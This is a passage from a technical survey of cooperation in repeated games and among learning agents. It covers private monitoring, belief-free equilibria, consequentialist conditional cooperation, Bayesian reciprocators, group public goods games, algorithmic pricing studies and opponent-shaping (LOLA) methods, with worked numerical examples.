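This theorem holds signal quality fixed as δ approaches 1. But when an agent acts more often, each step matters less and may also give it less information. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) lets δ and signal quality vary together. It derives a limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on their patience, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium. A δ near 1 therefore does little to support cooperation if each observation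 carries almost no information.

### When each player sees something different

With a public signal, Ann and Bob at least agree on when to punish. In George Stigler's 1964 model of secret price cuts, neither the firms' prices nor their sales are public, so each firm has only its own evidence. Game theorists call this private monitoring.

Suppose Ann and Bob each get a private signal about the other's last move. The signal is bad 10% of the time if the other cooperated and 50% of the time if the other defected. Both cooperate until they see a bad signal and then defect forever, again with δ = 0.9. Ann sees a bad signal after the first round. She knows that Bob's strategy was to cooperate, so the signal must be a false alarm. There is a 90% chance that Bob saw a good signal and is about to cooperate again. Ann can expect 16.5 points from then on if she starts to punish him, and 17.9 if she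 carries on as though her signal had been good.

Ann should therefore ignore the signal. But if she ignores bad signals, Bob can cheat without being punished, so the original strategies are not an equilibrium. A public signal avoids this problem because Ann would know that Bob had seen it too and was about to defect. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to this lack of shared information.

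One way around the difficulty is to make the partner indifferent. Suppose the private signals are now 95% accurate and Ann chooses her next move at random, with the following chances of cooperating.

| Ann's last move | After a good signal | After a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 100% | 51% |
| Defected | 54% | 30% |

Whenever Bob defects, he gains 1 or 2 points immediately, but he makes Ann less likely to cooperate in the next round by just enough to cancel the gain. If she starts by cooperating, he gets 2.89 a round whatever he does. Press and Dyson's rules for fixing a partner's average work in the same way. What Ann has seen no longer matters to Bob's decision, so he may as well use her rule too. If he does, they are in equilibrium.

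*Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2005) studies this type of equilibrium in general. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's plan is optimal whatever the other player has privately seen, so neither has to keep track of beliefs. The 2004 draft shows that strategies with only two internal states, like Ann's, are enough. Earlier papers by Piccione and by Ely and Välimäki had used such strategies to prove a folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma with private monitoring. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski found that the Prisoner's Dilemma is unusual, because in most other games belief-free equilibria support many of the folk theorem's payoffs but not all of them, even when the signals become almost perfectly accurate.

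Indifference also makes these equilibria fragile, because Bob has no more reason to follow the rule than to depart from it. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them, and that essentially none is evolutionarily stable. Other equilibria may do better. Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) proves that the folk theorem holds without communication for almost all two-player games in which each player's signals can take enough different values.

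### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

These theorems concern repeated one-round games, and they establish that equilibria exist without giving a designer a simple rule for an agent in a long game. Peysakhovich and Lerer's rule, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), needs much less information than amTFT. The agent learns a cooperative and a defecting policy in self-play, as amTFT does. But during the game it looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward per step is above a threshold

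T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD

and defects otherwise. Here ρ_CC is the long-run rate at which a cooperative agent earns rewards from a cooperative partner, and ρ_CD is the rate at which it earns them from a defector. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. Against a constant defector, the agent gets 0 once and then 1 in every later round, so its average stays below 2.7 and it keeps defecting. Against a constant cooperator, it gets 3 in every round and keeps cooperating.

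The agent can also return to cooperation. Suppose a partner defects for ten rounds, leaving the agent with 9 points, and then cooperates. The agent keeps defecting, which now earns it 5 points a round. After eight such rounds it has 49 points from 18 rounds, an average of 2.72, and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call making up for past defection in this way "giving flowers to apologize".

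Their theorem gives two long-run guarantees:

- If the partner follows the cooperative policy, both players end up earning what two cooperators earn.
- If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below T, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

The first guarantee holds even though an unlucky start may push the agent below T. Against a cooperator, its rewards average more than T, so its total eventually rises above the threshold. Once the margin is large enough, another unlucky run is very unlikely to erase it. The second guarantee holds because an agent whose average stays below T keeps playing its defecting policy. By assumption, that policy is half of a Nash equilibrium, so the partner can't earn more than the mutual-defection payoff against it.

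The theorem does not cover a partner who cheats only a little. In the example, a partner who defects in slightly under 10% of rounds keeps the agent's average above 2.7 and earns almost 3.2 a round, more than the 3 from always cooperating. Lowering α reduces this gain but makes the agent stricter, which leads to more false alarms. An amTFT agent tolerates cheating up to a fixed number of points, whereas a CCC agent's tolerance grows with the length of the game. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect 12 times in a row before the CCC agent in the example responded.

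Two CCC agents that have both fallen below their thresholds are also not guaranteed to return to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without accidents, they would defect forever, because mutual defection gives each of them only 1 per round, which keeps them below their thresholds.

### What the guarantees assume

The main assumption is reward ergodicity, meaning that a given pair of policies leads to the same long-run rewards whatever the starting state. Without it, low rewards might reflect a bad starting point instead of a bad partner. A fishery that one boat can empty would break the assumption, because once it is empty, catches no longer depend on how the boats behave.

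Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest a remedy for exceptions in which a lasting, unknown condition affects both players' rewards equally. If a drought halves both farmers' harvests, for example, each could judge the other by the ratio of their harvests or the difference between them. Unlike the basic rule, this requires seeing the partner's rewards.

Another assumption is that an agent loses nothing by mixing defection into its play against a cooperator. This can fail if a behaviour takes several steps. If cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, an agent that keeps changing its mind stays in the middle and earns nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer solve this by using a lower threshold for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so that the agent follows each policy for longer before it switches.

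Real games also end, so the agent needs a threshold that works after 50 steps as well as after a million. To set it, the agent simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector. The threshold at each step is 1 − α times a low percentile of the cooperators' total rewards so far, plus α times the average total for a cooperator facing a defector.

Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with the 10th percentile as the low percentile and α = 0.05. Suppose that after 100 steps the 10th-percentile total against a cooperator is 40 points and the average against a defector is 10. The threshold is then 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 10 = 38.5, and an agent with fewer points starts to defect. The low percentile allows for random rewards, different starting positions and cooperative partners who play slightly differently. The designer can compute the thresholds once, before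 any games begin, while an amTFT agent that relies on simulation must run new simulations during the game.

### The Fishery experiment

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other's side. Fish appear on both sides, swim across and mature on the way. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner.

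Suppose one fish starts on each side each period and the agents never miss a catch. If both leave the young fish, each gets 3 points a period. If both catch them, each gets 1. An agent that catches its young fish while the partner leaves its own gets 1 + 3 = 4, and the partner gets 0. Fishery is then a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents on their own rewards and 50 pairs on the sum of both agents' rewards. The selfish agents learned to catch everything, and the others learned to wait. The hidden side of the lake made cooperation harder to learn. Some standard methods, which train an agent by estimating the value of each situation it sees, failed here. The researchers suspect that the agent could not tell whether it had just eaten a young fish or let one go, although letting it go is much better for the pair. They used a method that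 doesn't rely on such estimates.

CCC agents, which did not see their partners' actions, played games of 1,000 steps against partners they had not trained with. They cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and they soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. Their partners did better by cooperating than by defecting.

### Rare, large losses

CCC also works in games where everything is visible, so Peysakhovich and Lerer could compare it with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma. They then tested a risky version in which a player who concedes a goal loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, instead of always losing 2, so the average loss is the same. The table uses the measures from the previous section, where a positive IncentC means that a partner does better by cooperating.

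| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the standard game, CCC, the simpler method, did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures. In the risky game, which lasted 1,000 steps, a partner gained 5.7 points by defecting against CCC but lost 2.5 by defecting against amTFT.

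An unconditional cooperator lost about 29 points to a defector in the risky game, or roughly 15 goals at an average loss of 2 points each. A CCC agent does not react until a goal brings a penalty, which first happens at the tenth goal on average. In about a fifth of games, none of the 15 goals would bring a penalty. An amTFT agent reacts to the goals themselves, because it estimates the partner's expected gain from playing that way.

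More time would help CCC, as the theorem implies. After n goals, the expected loss is 2n points and the standard deviation of the loss is 6√n, so the expected loss reaches twice the standard deviation only after 36 goals. At the same scoring rate, that would take about 2,400 steps.

Although amTFT protected itself against defectors, the risky game made it worse at cooperating with copies of itself. Two amTFT agents lost 3.6 points each playing each other, compared with 0.2 for two CCC agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that amTFT needs many more simulations here to estimate its partner's gains, because a single large penalty can distort an average.

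### Outcomes and intentions

The two methods differ in whether an agent judges its partner by outcomes or by intentions. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with an experiment by Cushman and colleagues, in which one person chose which of two dice to roll to divide a sum of money. One die usually gave an equal split, and the other an unequal one. A consequentialist judges the person by the resulting split, while an intention-based judge considers only the choice of die.

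If the choice of die is hidden, the split is evidence about which die the person chose. Suppose the fair die gives an equal split five times out of six, the unfair die does so once out of six, and people choose them equally often. After an unequal split, there is then a five-in-six chance that the person chose the unfair die. If the choice is visible, the split adds no information about it, and punishing someone for an unlucky roll of the fair die only wastes a chance to cooperate.

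This suggests judging intentions wherever they can be seen, but that requires all the information amTFT uses, while a CCC agent needs only its own rewards and enough time. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine evidence about intentions and outcomes. They add that people already do this, but give more weight to outcomes than an optimal rule would. In Cushman and colleagues' experiment, people responded strongly to the result of the die roll. People may therefore blame an agent they play with for its bad luck.

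### Inferring a partner's motives

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that treats each action as evidence about what the partner wants. Their Bayesian Reciprocator also allows for the chance that the action was a mistake. It chooses actions to maximize

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼRⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and bᵢⱼ is the probability it assigns to j having the same kind of utility function as itself. It cares fully about a partner it is sure is another Bayesian Reciprocator, and not at all about one it is sure is not.

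Suppose Alice and Bob take turns choosing whether to keep or to give, which costs the giver 1 and brings the other 3. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and b is the probability he assigns to Alice being one too. He gives if −1 + 3b is positive, so b must be above 1/3. In the researchers' simulations, an agent starts with a 50% belief that the other is like itself and divides the rest among the other types it considers. Suppose these are a selfish type, which cares only about itself, and an altruistic type, which always values others as much as itself. The table shows what Bob concludes from one move by Alice if 2.5% of moves are random errors.

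| Alice's move | Like Bob | Altruistic | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives on the first move | 66% | 33% | Under 1% |
| Keeps on the first move | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| Keeps after Bob kept | 66% | Under 1% | 33% |
| Gives after Bob kept | 2% | 96% | 1% |

Alice looks selfish if she keeps without provocation, but she may be retaliating fairly if Bob kept first. To tell the difference, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having each pair of players share one set of beliefs, based only on events both saw.

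Forgiveness follows from the same calculation. If Alice gives once and then keeps by accident, the two moves cancel out and Bob is back at 50%, so he still gives. If her accident comes on the first move, he keeps in return. Alice sees that a fair partner would have done the same, so she gives, which brings him back to 50%. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers in the same way, but nobody programmed this agent to track standing.

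A tit-for-tat player needs to know which move counts as cooperating, while a Bayesian Reciprocator needs only the payoffs. The researchers used this advantage by creating a Game Generator, which produces a new game for every interaction, with two or three players and randomly drawn options, costs and benefits. They placed Bayesian Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists in populations of ten. Players tended to copy the types that had earned the most.

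Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they stayed ahead of selfish players at error rates of up to about 30%. They could also succeed when no pair met twice, as long as players often saw how others behaved. In that setting they withstood error rates above 20% in players' moves, but selfish players won once about 7.5% of observations were wrong. Misperceptions do more damage because players who have seen different things still assume they share the same beliefs. This is again the problem of private monitoring.

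Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also ran the standard repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with populations of 100. The Bayesian Reciprocator's rivals included constant defection, tit-for-tat and its generous version, win-stay, lose-shift, Forgiver and an extortion strategy. It was the most common strategy at nearly all the settings they tried, whether players moved simultaneously or in turn. The other cooperative strategies broke down when error rates exceeded 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator survived rates two to three times as high.

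The simulation made it easier for the Bayesian Reciprocator to judge its partners, because the types it considered possible were exactly the ones present. It might find a partner of another type harder to judge. The selfish players also chose whatever gave them the highest payoff in the current interaction, without planning for later ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Bayesian Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. But a selfish player who plans ahead could fake it for most of a game, much as Kreps and colleagues' selfish player imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near.

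The Bayesian Reciprocator is also not self-interested in the sense used for the other agents, because its utility includes its partner's payoff. In a round that both players know is the last, it would still give up 1 point so that a partner it trusted gained 3, whereas a self-interested agent would keep the point. Selection, however, depends only on the payoffs players receive, so the type spread because caring about similar partners earned it more. The simulations included no player that cooperates until the last round and then keeps its point. Against a trusting Bayesian Reciprocator, such a player would earn 1 point more per match than one that also gave in the last round, and selection might favour it.

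## Reciprocity among more than two players

In a pair, a player who responds to cheating by withholding cooperation hurts only the cheater. Members of a larger group usually share the benefits of cooperation, so withholding it also hurts those who have cooperated all along.

### Why retaliation is blunt in a group

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In every round, each of n players may put 1 point into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of r, here 1.5, and all players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. Each point returns r/n to the player who put it in, which is 0.75 in a pair and 0.15 in a group of ten. Players therefore get back less than they put in from their own contributions, but if everyone contributes, each player gains 0.5 points a round.

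If Ann stops contributing in a group of ten, she gains 0.85 points. If Bob retaliates by withholding his own contribution for a round, Ann loses 0.15 points, but so does each of the eight other players, who together lose 1.2. At least six players would have to retaliate at once to cancel Ann's gain. Bob also saves 0.85 points by retaliating, so his behaviour looks the same as free-riding (sharing the pot without contributing to it).

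The whole group can play grim trigger, so that one missing contribution ends cooperation for good. A player who always contributes gets (r − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects gets r − r/n once and then nothing. Contributing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (1 − r/n)/(r − r/n).

With r = 1.5, δ must be at least 1/3 for two players and about 0.63 for ten. The threshold stays below 1/r, here 2/3, for any group size, so even large groups need only moderately patient players.

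A more tolerant rule lets cooperation survive a few defections, but it encourages free-riding. If all ten players keep contributing as long as at least eight did so in the last round, any one of them can stop without ending cooperation. Cooperation can then settle at eight contributors, who gain 0.2 points a round each, while the two free-riders gain 1.2 each. The contributors also need more patience (δ ≥ 0.81), because each has less to lose if cooperation ends. With fewer than seven contributors, those who contribute lose points even if cooperation lasts.

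### Mistakes in a group

If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, a round is error-free 98% of the time with two players and about 90% of the time with ten. Under grim trigger, a group of ten therefore cooperates for about 10 rounds on average before the first error, compared with 50 for a pair.

The table shows how this affects groups of different sizes that play grim trigger.

| Players | δ needed without errors | Rounds without an error | δ needed with 1% errors | Average gain per round at δ = 0.9 with errors (0.5 without) |
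|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 98% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 95% | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 67% | 0.99 | Not sustainable |

In a group of ten, cooperation is still an equilibrium for reasonably patient players, but errors destroy almost half its value. With 42 or more players, no δ is high enough to sustain cooperation. At 42, somebody defects by mistake in about a third of all rounds, so cooperation will probably end soon whatever Ann does, and she has little reason not to defect.

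As with two players, shorter punishments lose less of the gain from cooperation. With ten players and δ = 0.9, defecting for three rounds after any missed contribution is enough to deter cheating, and each player gains about 0.40 points a round instead of 0.27.

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, looked for rules that recover even faster. They modelled populations of 100 players, who could adopt any rule based on the number of contributors in the previous round (4,096 possible rules for groups of ten). Players made the wrong move 5% of the time, and games lasted 25 rounds on average. In groups of two to ten, populations favoured a rule called All-or-None, which contributes only after a round in which everybody or nobody contributed. With two players, this rule is the same as win-stay, lose-shift. After one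 mistake, everyone defects once and then returns to contributing.

Whether All-or-None succeeds depends on how many points a player gives up by contributing. Pinheiro and colleagues mostly set r to 0.85n, so in a group of ten a defector gains 0.15 points and then loses a round of cooperation worth 7.5. With r = 1.5 in the same group, the defector gains 0.85 and loses at most 0.5, so a single round of punishment doesn't deter cheating. At that value of r, All-or-None fails in any group of three or more.

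### Getting reciprocity started

A player who contributes first also takes the risk that the others will not reciprocate. Suppose each player either always defects or contributes until somebody defects, with r = 1.5 and δ = 0.9. In a pair, contributing is worthwhile if the partner is at least 6% likely to reciprocate. In a group of ten, it is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine others reciprocate is at least 19%. If they choose independently, each must be about 83% likely to reciprocate.

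Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested how group size affects cooperation among people. They kept the required δ the same across group sizes by fixing the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, and being the only cooperator or the only defector. People still cooperated less in larger groups, which the researchers attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

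Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied the same difficulty as an evolutionary problem in their 1988 paper *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups*. *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) revisits it with a more realistic model. In this model, reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue as long as a threshold number of players contributed in the previous round. When reciprocators are rare, most of them are grouped with defectors, so they contribute once and get almost nothing back.

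Reciprocators are more likely to meet if groups contain relatives, because relatives tend to inherit the same behaviour. In long games between pairs, a small chance of meeting another reciprocator is enough for rare reciprocators to spread, but in larger groups several must happen to be in the same group. The table uses the 2014 formula to give the average number of rounds a game must last for rare reciprocators to spread in groups of ten with r = 4.

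| Relatedness | At least 3 contributors needed | At least 8 contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 400 | About 200 million |
| 0.07 | 7 | About 800 |

The two values of relatedness come from genetic studies of human foragers, which disagree. At a relatedness of 0.07, a rare reciprocator has a 15% chance of sharing a group with at least two others, but only a 0.02% chance of sharing one with at least seven. If r is 2, a group of ten needs more than five contributors before each gets back more than they put in, and Boyd and colleagues find that the tolerant rule can't spread however long the game lasts.

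Tolerant rules can spread more easily, but they produce less cooperation. As reciprocators become more common, more defectors end up in cooperating groups and share the benefits without contributing. The population settles on a mixture in which a minority cooperates. Boyd and colleagues conclude that widespread cooperation in sizeable groups probably depends on punishing defectors directly rather than on withholding cooperation.

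They also correct the 1988 model, which treated every pair of group members as equally and independently related. The model therefore underestimated how often groups would contain several reciprocators, and so overestimated the relatedness that reciprocity needs. The correction matters most when relatedness is fairly high, but even with it, strict rules still fail in large groups.

### Punishing only the defector

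A group can avoid much of this problem if it can single out the defector. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expelling defectors can sustain cooperation even in games of fixed length. The threat is less credible if the remaining members would rather not shrink the group. In the public goods game above, they lose nothing by expelling a defector, because nine contributors still gain 0.5 points each. A mistake then removes one player instead of ending cooperation for all ten.

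Another possibility is to add a second game between pairs of players. In *Think global, act local* (Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, 2016), groups averaging 39 people played a public goods game, and after each round everyone also played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their two neighbours on a ring. People cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected on them. The pairwise game let people punish a free-rider without contributing less to the whole group.

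### Reciprocity with five learning agents

Eccles and colleagues tried to sustain cooperation among learning agents without a separate punishment. They trained groups of one selfish learner, the "innovator", and four of the imitators described earlier. An imitator's extra reward is −(N − N′)², where N is a score for its own recent treatment of others and N′ is the same score for the innovator. Recent actions count more than old ones, so an imitator can respond to defection within a game and later forgive it.

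They used two games that last 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, as in CleanUp-Lite, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers. As in Coins, some imitators used a hand-written score (in Cleanup, the amount of waste an agent had recently removed), and others used a learned one.

In Cleanup, the mixed groups cleaned and earned much more than groups of five selfish agents. In one typical game, the innovator occasionally went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents collected their apples on average when only 10% of the game had passed, compared with 50% for a perfectly steady harvest. Mixed groups also harvested too early at first, but later learned to harvest more sustainably.

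Two further tests in Cleanup suggest that reciprocity caused the improvement. Agents that only copied the innovator's general way of playing, without the reward for matching its treatment of others, did no better than selfish agents. Copies of an innovator that had learned to clean soon stopped cleaning when they were trained together without imitators.

The design gives the innovator unusual influence. Suppose five agents play the public goods game with r = 1.5 and the imitators match the innovators' average contribution. With one innovator, each point it contributes leads the four imitators to contribute a point each, so it gets back 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points and gains by contributing. With two innovators, a point from one of them raises each of the three imitators' contributions by only half a point. The contributor gets back 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 points, so it does better to free-ride. The experiments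 had only one innovator, so they provide little evidence about groups with several selfish members. The imitators are also not purely self-interested, because their extra reward makes them reciprocate whether or not doing so raises their payoff in the game.

The learned score also requires the players to be in equivalent positions. An imitator learns how the innovator's actions affect it, then uses the same estimates to judge how its own actions affect the innovator. Eccles and colleagues point out that this rules out asymmetric games.

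### When help can only travel in a circle

Sometimes a player can help only someone who cannot help in return. Suppose Ann can help only Bob, Bob only Carol, Carol only Dan, and Dan only Ann. A player who helps loses 1 point, and the recipient gains 2. If everyone helps, each gains 1 point a round, but ordinary tit-for-tat fails because Bob cannot repay Ann. She sees him give her nothing and stops helping.

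The players could instead pass on whatever treatment they received in the previous round. If Ann then stops helping for good, Bob stops one round later, then Carol, then Dan, so Ann still receives help for three rounds. Helping is worthwhile only if δ³ ≥ 1/2, which requires δ to be at least 0.79, or 0.93 in a circle of ten. If Dan can see what Ann did and respond directly, a δ of 1/2 is enough for a circle of any size.

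Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that looks for such circles. Like amTFT, it first learns different behaviours in self-play, here one for each set of players it might help. During the game, it estimates who can help whom and who is helping. It then reduces its help to players who give less than they receive, and limits its effort according to what it receives. Finally, it searches for the circles that carry the most help from itself back to itself, and helps the next players along them. If one player defects and the others can form a smaller circle, they can keep cooperating without the defector.

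They tested it in Collect, a game in which four agents each move around their own room picking up coins. A coin gives 2 points to the player of its colour, whoever picks it up, but a player who picks up another player's coin loses 1 point. By choosing which colours appeared in which rooms, they could let players help each other in pairs or only in a circle. The table gives results for the circular game in hundredths of a point per step, averaged over five runs of 500 steps. IncentC and Safety are defined as before, with all the other players using the strategy for IncentC and all of them defecting for Safety.

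| Strategy | Joint reward | IncentC | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

When players could help each other in pairs, ordinary tit-for-tat earned 64.1 and the graph-based version earned 67.1, a difference well within the spread between runs. So the graph makes a real difference only when help has to pass around a circle of players.

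The agent is weak at detecting cooperation. In a separate test on the circular game, Le Gléau and colleagues compared agents that were correctly told who could help and who was helping against agents that had to infer this from the others' moves. With inference, the joint reward fell only from 64.9 to 57.9, but IncentC fell from 14.5 to −16.0 and Safety from 0.3 to −14.1. These IncentC and Safety scores are close to those of an unconditional cooperator, so a selfish player would again do better by defecting. The joint reward stayed high because all four agents in that measurement used the same strategy and none tried to exploit the others.

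The method also requires every agent to see the whole game and everyone's moves. Each agent learns a separate behaviour for each set of players it might help, so the number of behaviours doubles with every player added.

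## Whether selfish learners discover reciprocity for themselves

Designers built reciprocity into most of the learning agents described so far, through a switching rule or an extra reward. A selfish learner might also discover reciprocity on its own, since two patient reciprocators earn far more than two defectors, but ordinary training seldom produces it. The methods that do better change which partners an agent trains with, or make it account for how its partner learns.

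### Training two selfish players together

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a very simple case in an appendix. Two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that has a 5% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts 20 rounds on average. Each agent sees only the two moves of the previous round and learns how often to cooperate after each of the four possible outcomes, so it could play tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. Play begins as if both agents had just cooperated, which favours cooperation. The agents learn by policy gradient, which makes moves more likely if they led to higher returns.

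The researchers varied the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. The agents cooperated reliably only when cooperating was the better move in every round, whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. People cooperate much more under similar conditions, as the experiments with random endings showed.

A simplified game with the usual payoffs shows what goes wrong. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability x in every round, whatever has happened. Ann cooperates with probability p after he has cooperated and q after he has defected. Over a long game she cooperates in a share a = q + (p − q)x of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

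Ann: 1 − a + 4x − ax
Bob: 1 − x + 4a − ax.

Ann's payoff falls as a rises, so if she treats Bob's x as fixed, she learns to lower both p and q, even though a high p would give Bob a reason to cooperate. When x is 1/2, Bob gains by cooperating more often only if 3p − 4q is greater than 1. If Ann's two probabilities start at random values between 0 and 1, this holds one time in six. Even when it does, Ann keeps lowering p, and once p is below 1/4, Bob always does better to cooperate less.

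This is one way to understand Lerer and Peysakhovich's explanation that learners often reach constant defection from more starting points than they reach conditional cooperation. Defection is also hard to leave. When Bob almost never cooperates, Ann rarely sees what happens after he does, so training changes p little in either direction.

### Why populations find reciprocity more easily than pairs

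Simulated evolution often does produce reciprocity. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that evolution has an advantage that a pair of learners lacks. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a population of defectors, and matches last ten rounds on average. As calculated earlier, reciprocating is then worthwhile if a partner is at least 6% likely to reciprocate, so the newcomers do better than the defectors once they make up about 6% of the population.

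In a pair, Ann's only partner is Bob. If she starts to reciprocate while he still defects, she loses points and her training reverses the change. For reciprocity to last, both would have to become reciprocal at about the same time.

In *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin (2026) had 100 agents learn by trial and error, and the more successful ones passed on their strategies. With the usual payoffs and a 2% chance of mistakes, the agents cooperated 81% of the time. Strategies that respond to the last two rounds made up 61% of the population. Cooperation persisted at error rates up to about 15%.

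Each of the paper's three two-round strategies also took over a population of constant defectors whenever it entered one, which the paper describes as ten times the rate expected by chance. A lone newcomer in a population of 100 would take over by chance only 1% of the time, so the invaders probably started as a group of about ten. This is evidence that a small group of reciprocators can spread, but a single one might still fail.

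### Price-setting algorithms that learned to punish

The best-known counterexample to the failure of selfish training comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated competing firms that set prices by Q-learning. Each firm's algorithm keeps updating its estimate of how much long-run profit each price will bring, given the previous round's prices, and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random price instead, but less often over time.

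The algorithms could not communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut its rival. The rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This pattern, which nobody had programmed, looks like the limited punishments used in the folk theorem.

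Later critics question what the algorithms had learned. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) analyses how the algorithm works and concludes that it gives no immediate reason for alarm. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) suggests that the high prices may come from incomplete exploration. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting pays.

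After a forced price cut, the rival punishes the cut and then returns to high prices. A failure to explore would not by itself produce this response, which is evidence against it as a complete explanation. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn the response, and at one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds take 57 years. The result shows that selfish learners can acquire a punishment strategy, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so in a real market.

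### Taking the partner's next lesson into account

Ann's mistake in the simplified game was to treat Bob as fixed. The method of Foerster and colleagues, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), corrects it. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays the same. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take an ordinary learning step of size η, and it tries to raise the payoff it will have after that step. Its direction of change is

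∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The second term multiplies how much the learner gains when the partner's strategy changes by how much the learner can influence that change.

In the simplified game, θ₁ consists of p and q, and θ₂ is x. Suppose all three start at 1/2 and η is 0.1. Ann gains 3.5 points for each unit that x rises. Raising p by one unit adds 3 to Bob's incentive to increase x, and raising q by one unit subtracts 4 from it.

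| Ann's chance of cooperating | Ordinary term | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Bob cooperates (p) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After Bob defects (q) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

An ordinary learner lowers p and q equally. The LOLA learner raises p and lowers q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat, although it still maximises only its own payoff. If Bob learns too slowly (η below about 0.07), the shaping term is too small and Ann lowers both probabilities.

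In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2, Foerster and colleagues reported that pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and got −1.04 and −1.98, respectively.

However, a LOLA learner needs to know its partner's payoffs, strategy and learning rule. When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the partner's strategy from its moves. When each entrant played a copy of itself, this version scored 0.43 and an ordinary learner scored 0.03, on a scale where the lowest-scoring entrant got 0 and the highest got 1.

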